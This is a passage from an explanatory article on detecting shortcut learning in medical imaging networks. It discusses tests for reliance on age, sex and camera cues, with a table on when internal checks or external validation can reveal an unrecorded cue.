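Some of that information may not come from training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, a 2026 study of brain scans, recommends running the same check on an untrained network and on the raw image. If the check identifies the site equally well from the untrained network, it provides little evidence about what training added.

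Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, compared chest X-ray networks that contained similar amounts of information about age. A classifier could estimate a patient's age from each network's representation with an average error of about nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on data where age was unrelated to the diagnosis, and by 47% per decade in networks trained on data where patients with the disease were about 11 years older than those without it.

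To test whether a network used age, Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions with more or less information about it. In the dataset with the 11-year gap, versions with more age information also had larger differences in performance between ages (rank correlation 0.67). In the dataset without an age gap, the two were not significantly related. The test can also give evidence against a suspected cue. A skin-disease network was much worse at recognising acne in older people, but changing its age information did not significantly affect this difference.

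Sharma also tested whether glaucoma classifiers use age and sex, by removing both from the classifiers' features. Removing any information can reduce accuracy, so Sharma compared the loss with the loss from removing directions calculated after shuffling ages and sexes among the patients. Researchers could run the same test for cameras. However, removal can be incomplete. After one method had made age undetectable to any linear classifier, a small neural network could still detect it.

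### When nobody has recorded the cue

All these methods, and the comparison of agreeing and conflicting cases, need a label for the cue. External validation doesn't need one, but it can reveal only cues that the two sites don't share.

| | Link changes at the new site | Link stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know and have recorded the cue | Either approach can reveal it | Internal checks can reveal it |
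| Nobody has recorded the cue | External validation can reveal it | Neither approach is likely to reveal it |

A test at another clinic would probably have revealed a failure in the networks trained on Alutaibi and Alazmi's pool, but a fall in AUROC would not have shown that image width was the cue. The audit identified the width from the files alone, but it would have missed a cue that did not show up in width, colour, framing or source.

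Researchers may not realise that such a cue exists. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* plots, in two dimensions, the features that three retinal models extracted from images in the IDRiD collection. The images formed two clusters for all three models, although they were reportedly taken with one type of camera at one location. The paper suggests that something may have changed during the eight years of collection. Without a record of such a change, researchers cannot balance it in the training data or penalise a network for learning it.

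Removing a recorded camera cue might still help a model at a new clinic. In 2024, Müller and colleagues proposed separating signs of diabetic retinopathy from camera effects and testing the result at another hospital. The 2026 benchmark used altered test sets from the original collections, so it does not show whether this separation would help a fundus model perform better at another hospital.
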